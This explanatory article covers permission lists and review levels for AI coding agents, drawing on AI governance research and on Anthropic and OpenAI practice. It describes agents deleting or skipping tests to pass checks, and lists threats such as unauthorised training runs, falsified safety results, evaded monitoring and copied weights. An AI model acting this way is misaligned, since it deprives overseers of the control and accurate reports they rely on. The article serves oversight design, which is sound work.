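# Permission lists and default review levels for AI agents in software development

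## What a permission list is and who proposed it

A permission list is a written record of which actions an organisation lets its AI agents take and how much human review each action needs. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files, rather than only producing text. The idea of a permission list comes from software development, where companies use agents heavily to write and change code.

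A permission list is a company's written decision, made in advance, about which actions an AI agent may take itself and which need a person's review. Suppose an agent has fixed a fault in the program that calculates customers' bills, and its change passes the tests. The next steps are to add the change to the company's shared code and then to put the new version into service, where it will charge real customers. In the list, the company sets out whether the agent may take each step itself or whether, for example, an engineer must read the change first. If the company has never considered the matter, the agent can do whatever its login allows.

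### What coding agents do

A coding agent is a language model that operates a computer through a surrounding program. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the model produces a command, such as one to open a file. The program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop can run for hours. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of AI use inside the company, describes a typical case. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated the debugging flag that triggered the crash. It had confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

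Production code runs a live service that customers or colleagues depend on, unlike scripts and experiments that someone runs once and throws away. Programmers rarely edit the shared copy directly. They make their changes in a separate copy and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to add those changes to the shared code. The pull request shows every changed line so that a colleague can comment on the change or reject it. Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared code.

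Deployment means putting code into service. A company also deploys an AI model when it makes the model available to the public or its own staff. Some companies deploy code weeks after merging it. In others, a merge triggers deployment automatically, so permission to merge is in effect permission to deploy.

A training run is the computation that creates or changes an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit data. Runs range from minutes on one chip to weeks or months on thousands. A credential is a password, key or digital token that proves to a computer system that its holder is allowed in. An agent needs credentials to do almost anything outside its own working folder, but a credential check cannot show whether anyone wanted the action that follows. In Anthropic's case, the engineer decided on the spot to allow the cluster access.

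### How much code AI now writes

AI systems write most of the new code at the leading laboratories. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a company stock-market filing cited in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives 75% for Google in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck there, so there is already pressure to let some changes through with less review or none.

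These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, more than 80%, is the share of lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The rise from 80% in May to 90% in September may therefore be partly due to a different way of counting. The longer trend is less doubtful, since the share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Statements from individual engineers are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026) reported several in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, but these engineers were describing their own work, not a company-wide share.

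The volume of code matters more for review than the share does. Europa Press reports that in the three months to the end of September 2026, Anthropic's average daily volume of contributed code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic warns that counting lines measures quantity over quality and overstates the gain in productivity. That warning is fair, but reviewers still have to read the lines, whatever their quality.

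Some companies have responded by adding machine review. At Anthropic, a separate AI system reads every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. When the company ran this system on its past changes, it found that the system would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The review is useful, but it would have missed about two thirds of those bugs.

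Google's 75% figure refers to code that AI generated and engineers then approved, according to EconoTimes. If this approval is treated as a rule, it is one line of a permission list, with an action (adding AI-generated code) and the review it needs (an engineer's approval). The figure doesn't show how closely engineers check the code or whether every team at Google works under the same rule.

### The proposal

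The idea of collecting such rules into one list and treating the list as something to measure comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March. Alan Chan, the corresponding author, works at GovAI, which researches AI governance. The paper is about using AI to carry out AI research and development, from choosing which ideas to test to writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results. Chan and colleagues argue that the existing data on this are poor. Most come from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and one can learn little from a benchmark score about how much work a company hands over to AI or what happens to human oversight when it does.

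They therefore propose 14 metrics. Some come from experiments, some from staff surveys and some from records of daily operations. The rest describe how a company is organised. Permission lists (Metric #14) are in this last group, along with researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power and the share of spending that goes to computing.

Under the proposal, an organisation would list the actions that its AI systems may take and state what level of human review or approval each one needs, if any. Chan and colleagues give four examples of actions: changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model, and accessing sensitive systems or data. The organisation would report a default for each action and record any notable deviations from it. Chan and colleagues call this default the "default permission level". "Default review level" is more exact, because the levels differ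 mostly in the amount of review, from none to outright prohibition. A deviation is a recorded exception for a named team, system or period. In a hypothetical example, a company might require one engineer's approval for any change to production code, and record as a deviation that the help pages team lets its agent merge corrections without review.

A permission list records policy. Chan and colleagues contrast it with another of their metrics, a survey of researchers about how far AI was actually involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or releasing a model. A company could permit its agents to start training runs even though its researchers never let them. Another could reserve release decisions for people who then adopt an AI system's recommendation every time. In both cases the survey results would differ from what the list suggests, which is a good reason to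 use the two together.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of the metric as moderate to high. Organisations that use agents for research and development must already decide on permissions and access controls (the technical means, such as credentials, that allow or prevent an action), so they would only need to document those decisions systematically. Of the six metrics that the paper links to the need for oversight, only tests for misaligned behaviour in AI models get a higher rating. The paper also names permission lists among the most feasible places for a company to start tracking how automation affects oversight, along with the survey on high-stakes decisions and software that logs how researchers spend their time, although it rates the survey's own feasibility as only low to moderate.

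The argument for feasibility is plausible, but Chan and colleagues cite no company that has compiled such a list. They also rate its sensitivity as moderate to high, since a detailed list could expose a company's security practices to outsiders.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues base their case for permission lists on a small set of definitions, including one of oversight. An actor has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the desired outputs. Their example of such control is reviewing AI-generated work for errors. An engineer falls short of this definition by approving a pull request without understanding what the code does, or by understanding the code but having no power to stop the merge.

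Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight achieved is how much it actually gets. The difference between the two is the oversight gap, which is what Chan and colleagues ultimately care about:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula is less precise than it looks because the paper gives no unit for either term. Chan and colleagues also decline to say how much oversight would be enough. Oversight costs money and slows research, and people differ over how much money and speed they would give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore consider whether demand is rising or falling and set aside its absolute level.

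Oversight capacity is the ability to oversee work, including the expertise to understand it and the staff time and monitoring tools to control it. A company can have this capacity without using it if, to save money or through negligence, it doesn't have its engineers review an agent's changes.

Automation could raise or lower both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Chan and colleagues expect demand to rise if AI systems make more errors than people do, if they produce code and experiments faster than people did, or if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Demand would fall if the systems made fewer errors than people. Capacity could grow because agents leave extensive logs and free researchers from routine work. It could also shrink, because a company might then employ fewer researchers, and those who stay might lose the detailed knowledge of the code needed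 to spot mistakes.

### What the list would measure

Chan and colleagues connect permission lists to two of the quantities they want to track, the extent of automation and oversight demand. A company that lets agents launch large training runs on their own has probably automated more of its research than one that only lets them suggest edits. The most extensive permission would let an AI system design and build its successors unaided. Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely in that way without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to Europa Press's report on the company's filing.

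Chan and colleagues say only that demand for oversight could be higher where AI systems may take significant actions without human review. The likeliest reason is that errors then have more serious consequences. If an agent can only open a pull request, someone can still find its mistakes before the merge. If it can merge and deploy alone, the same mistakes can reach customers, so the process needs more checking elsewhere, perhaps through monitoring or later audits. When a company stops asking an engineer to read each change before the merge, the oversight achieved may well fall too. But a permission list doesn't show whether anyone does the additional checking, so the paper doesn't count it as a measure of oversight achieved.

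Chan and colleagues name three limitations of permission lists. Actual practice may differ from the documented permissions. It is hard to describe actions in terms that are specific enough to be meaningful but general enough to compare organisations. The list also doesn't account for how reliable the AI systems are.

They also note that the metric would be useful only if somebody collected permissions from every team and updated the list regularly. No single person in a large company is likely to know all the permissions, and the pace of development makes regular updates harder. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent analysis had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined the same month that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-assisted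 research doubling the pace of progress. It based this judgement on the models it expects to build, not on those it has. A permission that a team grants with one model in mind may apply to a considerably more capable one within months.

The organisation first has to define the actions of interest. The paper's four examples are a start, but "modifying production code" covers both fixing a typo on a help page and rewriting the login system, and few companies would want the same rule for both.

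## List the actions agents may take

A company can start its list with the systems an agent can reach, then name what the agent can do in each one. This is more reliable than asking each team what it uses agents for, because the answers would cover only the intended uses.

### Start with what an agent can reach

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines "blast radius" as the resources and effects that a mistake or break-in can reach before the next authorisation decision. An agent's blast radius depends on its credentials, the files it may open, its network connections, the tools it can call, the access others have delegated to it and the services that will act on its behalf. Written instructions don't reduce it, because an agent that holds a password to the customer database can still open the database after someone has told it not to.

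The services that act for an agent are the hardest part to find. The agent that fixed the billing program might hold no credential for the servers where the program runs, but if it is allowed to merge and merging triggers deployment, it can still deploy. Someone who checked only its credentials would miss this.

For each system, the company can then check which of these actions the agent can take: read, create, change, delete, send, run and grant access. It might find that the billing agent can delete records in the test database and post in the staff chat, although nobody planned for either. An agent isn't necessarily allowed to do everything its access makes possible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that access to a repository (the store of a project's code) does not imply authority over secrets or deployment.

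The inventory should also include actions that the company forbids. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) lists 15 permissions for an example company. One allows agents to read databases, but none allows them to write to databases, because company policy never permits it. Someone who saw only the 15 permissions couldn't tell whether writing was banned or had been left out by mistake. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft scheme for describing the agents that banks use, avoids this problem by asking for explicit, separate lists of permitted and prohibited actions.

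An agent's reach can also change faster than anyone can record it. The payments company Stripe has a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams continuously create and modify their own agents, so an agent-by-agent inventory would soon be out of date. For platforms like this, Hsu and colleagues propose a closed register of tools, with standards for admitting new ones, and a stated limit on what any agent on the platform can do. The company could draw up its inventory from the register.

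### How finely to divide the actions

Chan and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to make actions both specific and comparable. To illustrate what a company could share in a summary, they contrast agents that cannot modify production code on their own with agents that can commit to any repository on their own. (To commit is to save a set of changes in a repository's history.) Both descriptions could be true of one company, even though they sound like opposite policies. Its agents might commit freely to separate branches in every repository, while a person approves every merge into the shared code.

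A list of shell commands, the typed instructions that an agent gives to an operating system, has the opposite problem of being too specific. An agent can delete a file with the delete command, with a two-line script or through the tool that tracks code versions, so a rule about one command doesn't cover the other methods. Two companies with different tools would also have few commands in common to compare. In addition, the same operation can have very different effects in different places. On the scientific computing platform in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change to an agent's own configuration could alter its permissions.

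A two-layer list avoids much of this. The upper layer has a few general actions that mean the same thing in every organisation. Under each action, each organisation lists sub-actions that refer to its own systems.

Hsu and colleagues' list is close to an upper layer. It has twelve classes of action, graded mainly by how hard they are to undo. They class opening a pull request as a reversible internal write and put merging code in the next class up, as "semi-reversible". They put deploying to production in the same class as changing permissions, and describe that class as irreversible and risk-amplifying. The 15 permissions in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* are closer to a lower layer. Each one matches a type of credential that the company can issue, which makes the list easier to enforce.

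The company also has to decide when to stop dividing actions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, 2026), which breaks AI research into tasks, splits a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. The company can likewise split an action if it would want different review for its parts. Fixing a typo on a help page and rewriting the login system then become two sub-actions, but fixing typos on two different help pages remains one.

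Suppose one company deploys code weekly, after a release manager has checked it, and another deploys automatically at each merge. If both record "merge" as semi-reversible, their lists look the same, even though a bad merge reaches customers immediately at the second company. Classifying each sub-action by its furthest effect fixes this, because the second company's merge then counts as a deployment.

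With that rule, the two layers work reasonably well for ordinary code, but less well for AI development if the upper layer comes from banking. None of the twelve classes clearly fits launching a training run. The closest is "analyse / compute", which Hsu and colleagues treat as having nothing to reverse, but a large run can use weeks of computing time that can't be recovered. They do say that experts would have to adapt the details for other fields. For an AI developer, the four examples from Chan and colleagues are a better upper layer.

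The lower layer will still be hard to compare between companies. If a company reports only one fact about each general action, it should probably be the most consequential sub-action that an agent may take without review, because an average would hide it.

### The four example actions in detail

The table divides the four examples into possible sub-actions. A company would replace them with its own.

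| General action | Possible sub-actions |
|---|---|
| Change production code | Open a branch; propose a change; approve a change; merge it; deploy it; roll it back |
| Start training runs | Resume a stopped run; change an existing run's settings; launch a run below a compute threshold; launch one above it; change the training data or reward |
| Deploy models | Offer a model to a few staff; offer it to all staff; connect it to company systems; offer it to some customers; offer it to all customers; publish its weights |
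| Reach sensitive systems or data | Read personal data; read credentials or model weights; change records; delete records; copy data out of the company |

For production code, approval needs its own entry, because a rule that every change needs one approval loses its point if a second agent can give it. Rolling back, which means restoring the previous version, also differs from the other steps because it is often urgent, and a company may want an agent to do it at night without waking anyone. But the previous version may contain a security hole that the newer one closed. The company should also divide these steps by the part of the code they affect, since it may want agents to merge corrections to help pages but not changes to payment code.

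Training runs need a threshold because their cost varies so much. A company might set it at 100 chip-hours, equivalent to running 100 chips for one hour. Resuming a run after a machine failure is usually routine. But a list that covered only launching and resuming runs would have omitted Claude's work on Anthropic's crashing training jobs, which involved changing the settings of running jobs.

The reward is the score a training program uses to determine which of a model's outputs to reinforce. Changing the reward or the training data may take one line of code and no extra computing power, yet it can alter how the finished model behaves for everyone who uses it. A company that based its rules only on computing power would let these changes through.

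A permission list can divide model deployment into release to staff and release to the public. Release to staff isn't always safer, because a model that staff use as a coding agent may hold credentials that no customer's copy would have. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the hardest step to undo because other people can keep copies.

Reading sensitive data is a separate action from other read-only access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a read-only credential limits what an agent can change but not what it can disclose, because anything the agent reads may leave the company in its output. Software practitioners seem to make the same distinction. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only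 access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data.

### What makes one action riskier than another

Five attributes show fairly well which sub-actions deserve attention: whether people can undo the action, how many people or systems it affects, how much computing power it uses, whether it exposes secrets, and whether it makes later oversight harder. A sub-action's name alone doesn't show whether it deserves attention. The ratings below are illustrative.

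| Sub-action | Can people undo it? | Who or what is affected | Compute | Secrets | Later oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge a help-page correction | Easily | A few readers | Negligible | None | No effect |
| Deploy a billing change | The code, yes; wrong charges, slowly | All customers | Low | Possible | Little effect |
| Launch a large training run | No, the computing time is gone | Teams waiting for chips | High | Low | Little effect |
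| Change the reward | Easily before the run, at great cost after it | Everyone who uses the model | Low | None | Possibly large |
| Read stored credentials | No, though staff can replace them | Every system they open | Negligible | High | Possibly large |
| Switch off a failing test | Easily, if someone notices | Everyone who relies on the test | Negligible | None | Large |

Hsu and colleagues treat reversibility as the main attribute. They consider an agent that reads without supervision less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. But they say sensitive data can considerably raise the risk of a read-only agent, so they also record data sensitivity and the range of people affected. That seems right, and it is a reason not to merge the attributes into one score. For example, switching off a test would score low on nearly every attribute but could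 hide every later mistake in that part of the code.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the systems around it, such as backups. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed was wary of letting agents delete anything and relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. If a company rates deletion as reversible because it has backups, it should record that assumption next to the rating. Otherwise the rating may stay in place after the backups stop.

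An inventory can't include everything people consider when deciding whether to grant a request. In the same survey, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task they had given the agent. A list can establish that agents may read the payroll folder, but it has to be judged at the time of the request whether an agent fixing a help page has any reason to open it.

### Actions that are easy to overlook

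Several important actions look like ordinary file edits or routine use of a tool, so a company can easily leave them out.

One such action is starting other agents. Hsu and colleagues put this in the last of their twelve classes, along with passing credentials to another agent, and describe its effect as "amplifying". Anthropic says the built-in agents that Claude can start in Claude Code inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. A company can't assume the same when an agent starts another through a separate service with its own credentials. The work may also be harder for people to follow. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to perceive what such sub-agents were actually doing.

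Changing build and deployment configuration is another action to list. These files set how a company's tools assemble the code, which tests they run and where they send the result. They often sit in the same repository as the code, so an agent with permission to edit code can usually edit them too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces one coding agent's instructions, which class changes to this configuration as hard to reverse and require the user's confirmation. The instructions also require confirmation for changes to shared infrastructure or permissions.

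Tests and monitoring need entries in the list because an agent can meet its goal by weakening them. An agent told to make all the tests pass can delete the one that fails, and an engineer who sees a green tick next to the change may not look for the missing test. Similarly, an agent can stop repeated warnings by raising the alarm threshold, and engineers may not notice the change.

Permission changes can let an agent bypass the other limits on the list. These changes include editing the agent's own settings, adding it to a group with wider access, and using a service that issues new credentials. The last is easy to miss because an agent may have little access until it requests more.

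### Checking the inventory against AI research work

The list of four general actions still leaves gaps for a company that develops AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is useful for checking that list. The paper came out of a two-day workshop where 20 participants from several countries discussed what could go wrong once AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering.

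Several of the actions that Clymer and colleagues single out involve computing power. Agents might start training runs without authorisation, or use large amounts of inference (running a trained model) to look for ways around safety measures. They might also set up an unauthorised internal deployment, in which AI systems do dangerous work on the company's own servers without its knowledge. The researchers recommend tools to detect such misuse and mention compute limits on experiments as one possible measure. Agents might also interfere with the research itself by putting harmful material into training data, falsifying the results of safety experiments, inserting bugs, or undermining safety measures. The researchers also warn that agents might copy their own software, including their weights, out of the company.

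"Unauthorised" has a clear meaning only if the company has written down what it authorises. Staff who find a training run that an agent started last night can't judge it without knowing whether agents may start runs of that size. The paper also suggests entries for the permission list that the four examples leave out: generating training data, grading another model's outputs, and running or reporting safety tests. All three are ordinary research tasks that a company might hand over without thinking of them as permissions.

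However, the inventory can't record why an agent takes an action. An agent that searches for weaknesses in a monitoring system may be doing the job its team gave it, using the same commands as an agent that intends to evade the monitor. A compute limit restricts how much of this work either agent can do, but monitoring is needed to tell them apart.

Epoch AI's breakdown is broader, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Denain, Kwon and Ho modelled the breakdown on O\*NET, a database of tasks in about 1,000 US occupations, but found its entries far too broad for AI research. "Run" alone covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping computer clusters working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI's breakdown is much more detailed than *Automation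 of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which identified six areas of work from interviews with eight researchers and engineers. Owen had already identified monitoring runs and allocating compute as separate jobs, however.

The list names tasks rather than actions, so a company can't simply copy it. For example, monitoring a run includes watching it, which needs only read access, and fixing it, which may mean restarting it or changing its settings. Epoch AI's ratings express the authors' view of how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings don't show what a company permits, since a company could forbid its agents to do a task rated 5.

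The breakdown is more useful as a checklist. Staff can ask which actions an agent would need to carry out each task. This would probably turn up compute allocation between teams, which Chan and colleagues include among high-stakes decisions in their survey metric but not among their four example actions. However, Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list based on human workflows would then miss those methods. An inventory that starts from what agents can access is less likely to have this problem, because an agent needs computers and data however it does research.

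### When permitted steps add up

Even a complete list of permitted actions can allow something nobody intended. Suppose a company lets an agent edit any file in its own branch and merge a change if all the tests pass. Merging triggers deployment. The agent edits the test settings so that the tests skip the payments folder, rewrites a payment function and merges the result. The rules allowed each step, but nobody at the company decided that an agent could deploy untested payment code.

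The steps can all be the same. With a limit of 100 chip-hours per run, an agent could launch 50 runs of 90 chip-hours each and use 4,500 in total. The company would also need to limit the total chip-hours an agent can use in a day or a week.

The steps can also belong to different agents. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Together, the agents do something none of them could do alone. Hsu and colleagues would record this combined action for the whole system, note where in the chain a control applies, and test the agents together.

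Staff cannot check every combination, because even without repeats, twenty sub-actions form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered sequences of three. A more practical method is to start with each action that the company has forbidden or reserved for people, and ask whether an agent could bring about the same result through steps that it may take freely. If it could, staff look for the step where a check would be least disruptive. In the payments example, that step is the change to the test settings. The company could make this change a separate entry that always needs an engineer's approval, and leave the other steps as they are.

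## Set the default level of review for each action

After listing the actions, a company can choose a default review level for each one. "Needs human approval" is too vague to be a level because it doesn't specify who approves the action, when, or what they check before approving it.

### A scale of six levels

The scale below specifies those points for each level. An automated reviewer is a separate AI system that approves or refuses an agent's proposed action in place of a person.

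| Level | Who reviews | When | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Nobody | Never | Nothing |
| Logged and sampled | A person, for a stated share of actions | Afterwards, within a stated time | The log, the agent's instructions and the result |
| Automated reviewer | A separate AI system | Before the action | The proposed action and a stated part of the agent's session |
| One human | Someone in a named role, such as the code's owner | Before the action | The whole change, its test results and the systems it affects |
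| Two humans | Two people who decide separately | Before the action | The same material, but not each other's verdict |
| Prohibited | Nobody, because nobody can approve it | Never | Nothing, though staff may investigate attempts |

A company that reviews actions by sampling has to state how many it will check. If 5% of items have a fault, a reviewer who picks at random must check 45 for a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty item. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives this figure for audits of research teams, but the arithmetic is the same for agents' actions. If only one action in 500 has a fault, the reviewer must check about 1,150. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for finding common mistakes that people can reverse, but poorly for finding rare ones.

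The levels get more restrictive down the table, but a more restrictive level doesn't always give better oversight. An automated reviewer can check every action without any person understanding them. A person who samples actions afterwards will understand a few, but too late to prevent any harm. A company can combine the two, for example by having an automated reviewer check every action and a person read 2% of them the following week, and should then record both levels.

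The same action may need different levels of review in different environments. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to developing software with Claude, recommends letting agents deploy freely in development, where mistakes don't reach customers. In production, the agent prepares the release and a named release manager authorises it. Staging, a copy of the live service used for testing, falls in between. On the scale above, deployment might need no review in development and review by one person in production.

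### What counts as human review

In discussing a metric for defects in AI-generated work, Chan and colleagues point out that companies may define human review differently. One company may count a quick glance while another counts only a detailed audit, and both would appear as "one human" in a permission list.

Anthropic's playbook requires a code owner to approve pull requests, but it reserves human review for regulated and critical code and has AI systems review the rest. An owner could therefore meet the approval requirement after reading only the AI reviewer's findings. That may be a sensible use of the owner's time, but the approval wouldn't mean that a person had read the code.

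The company should say what the reviewer must do and whether the engineer who gave the agent its task may be the reviewer. That engineer wants the task finished and may share the misunderstanding behind an agent's mistake, so a colleague is usually a better choice for production merges. A prompt that shows a single command also gives the reviewer much less information than a full pull request.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who would have to explain it without AI-generated answers. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depended on the work. The proposed interviews could last up to ninety minutes, which is far too slow for every merge. But a company could define human review by a smaller version of the test,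 in which the reviewer must be able to explain what a change does and how it could fail before approving it.

### When review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help the company choose between reviewing an action beforehand and letting it go ahead:

review beforehand if p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action would cause harm, q is the chance that the reviewer would catch the problem, L is the loss if the harm occurred, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. The left-hand side is the average loss that one review prevents.

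Suppose one in 500 of an agent's production merges would cause harm, at an average loss of $50,000. A reviewer catches 60% of the harmful merges, and each review costs $40. Each review then prevents an average loss of $60 (1/500 × 0.6 × $50,000), so it is worth its cost. Now suppose the agent requests a read-only query on an internal database. The chance of harm is one in 10,000, the loss would be $5,000, and the reviewer again catches 60% of problems. The review prevents an average loss of only $0.30 but costs $4, so the company should let the query run without review. If the database held payroll records and a leak would cost $500,000, the same review would prevent an average loss of $30 and be worth its cost.

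In both original cases, review breaks even when p is one in 750. A rough estimate of p is enough for the query, which is far from that point, but the merge is close to it. If a better model halved the rate of harmful merges to one in 1,000, reviewing a merge would prevent only $30 of expected loss, less than the $40 the review costs.

The value of q depends on how closely the reviewer looks. A one-minute glance at the merge might cost $2 and catch 5% of problems, which prevents $5 of loss. The glance also passes the rule, but the company would be wrong to record it as a review that prevents $60.

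The same arithmetic can help choose between levels of review. A second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would catch 60% of the 40% of harmful merges that the first missed. This prevents another $24 of expected loss, which is less than the $40 the second review costs. A second reviewer becomes worthwhile when the loss from a harmful merge exceeds about $83,000.

An automated reviewer can also change whether human review is worthwhile. Suppose the automated reviewer costs $1 per merge and catches half of the harmful ones. If the human reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's, human review then prevents only $30 of further loss and fails the rule. If the person would catch everything the machine catches and a little more, human review prevents only $10 of further loss. If the person would catch all the problems that the machine misses, it prevents $50 and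 is still worthwhile. To decide whether to use both, a company therefore needs to know which problems each reviewer misses as well as the two catch rates.

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar calculation for deciding which comments an AI code reviewer should make. It multiplies the chance that a comment is correct by the cost it would save, then subtracts the cost of having a person check the comment and the expected damage from a false alarm. The simpler rule above leaves out false alarms. If a human reviewer wrongly held up one good merge in 20, at $200 each time, this would add nearly $10 to the $40 cost, and review would be only just worthwhile in the merge example.

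### Where the rule fails

Often nobody knows p. If an agent has made 500 merges without causing harm, its true rate of harmful merges could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below the break-even point of one in 750, the company would need about 2,250 harmless merges in a row. A new model may behave differently, so the count would have to start again. Starting with human review and relaxing it as evidence accumulates is safer than guessing a low p.

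The rule is also unreliable for irreversible or catastrophic losses. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion of damage, a review that catches 60% of problems prevents an average loss of $6,000. If the chance is one in a billion, the review prevents an average loss of $6. No company has enough experience to tell those two chances apart. The average also doesn't show whether the company would survive the loss, and the company may not count damage to people outside it. For such actions, the company should set the review level directly. It might require review by two humans before an agent publishes a model's weights, and prohibit agents from switching off their own monitoring.

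Errors that many agents share are another problem. Suppose 500 agents each merge one change a day, and on average one merge in 500 is harmful. If their errors are independent, there will be about one harmful merge a day. If they all run the same model and have the same flaw, there could be none for 499 days and then 500 in one day. The average is the same, but staff who can reverse one harmful merge a day may not be able to reverse 500. An automated reviewer that uses the same model might also have the flaw, in which case q would be close to zero that day.

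An action can pass the rule and still not be acceptable. In the merge example, the reviewer still misses 40% of the harmful merges, which costs $40 per merge on average, and the review costs another $40, so the merge should be worth at least $80 to the company. The company should prohibit any action whose benefit doesn't cover the cost of review and the remaining risk.

### The case against asking too often

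The rule treats each review as a separate expense, but reviewers have limited attention. Suppose an engineer reviews ten merges a day and catches 60% of the harmful ones. The company then also asks the engineer to approve 200 read-only queries, and the catch rate for merges falls to 40%. Each merge review now prevents $40 of loss instead of $60, so the company loses $200 more a day on merges. It also spends $800 on query reviews that prevent at most $60 of loss.

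In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, Gomes and McPeak argue that asking for permission too often creates a safety problem of its own. People who have approved many requests tend to stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval.

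Frequent approval requests also lead people to remove the checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes this among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions, and others write standing rules that let whole families of commands run without approval. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". Since a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs, this rule allows almost anything. One user had given standing approval to a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

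Anthropic found the same habit among its customers. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with less review than one that requires it for a few important actions.

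Before replacing prompts with an automated reviewer, a company can move harmless, common actions to "no review". OpenAI's documentation for its automated reviewer, *Auto-review*, advises users to do this when too many mundane actions need approval. For example, they can let the agent write to a scratch folder or run one specific test command without review.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Until then, users had to choose between frequent requests for approval and Full Access mode, which had no sandbox. A sandbox limits which files, networks and systems an agent's commands can reach. Auto-review keeps the sandbox but has a second agent decide whether the first may do something outside it. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It is meant to let agents work for long periods without a person standing by, while still blocking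 actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm.

Codex works inside the sandbox until it needs something outside, such as a blocked website or a file in another folder. It then sends a request to the reviewer, which receives the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, the relevant commands and their outputs, and the proposed action, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a materially safer method or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the system stops Codex's current turn. A user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

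Trębacz and colleagues illustrate their results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer checked the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone, so stops fell by a factor of 240 in this example. OpenAI gives a general figure of roughly 200 but warns that the ratios depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

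About 93% of these actions had no review, 7% had an automated reviewer, and three reached a person. A company that listed "automated reviewer" for everything Codex does would be wrong about most of its actions. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer from the 9,280 unreviewed actions, but it doesn't check whether the code Codex writes there is correct.

In a test on OpenAI's own traffic from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. The figure therefore measures how rarely the reviewer obstructs users, not how safe its decisions are. If some users had approved dangerous requests without reading them, the reviewer would have scored higher by approving them too.

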